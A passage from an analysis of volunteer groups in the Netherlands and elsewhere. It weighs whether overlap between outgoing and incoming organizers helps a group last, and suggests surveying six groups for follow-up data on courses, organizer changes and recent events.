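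Overlap between old and new leaders might help a group last, or it might be easier to arrange in a group that is already doing well. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing whether the groups in Munich, Würzburg and Uppsala had similar overlap before they stopped, but none has published enough information to show this.

HenningB and Herbert collected the 2023 figures by contacting the Dutch groups directly. An easy way to start would be to ask the same six groups how many people have completed a course since then, how many times their organizers have changed, and when they last ran an event. The answers would still be self-reported, but unlike the directory's labels, they would measure what the groups did after their founders left.
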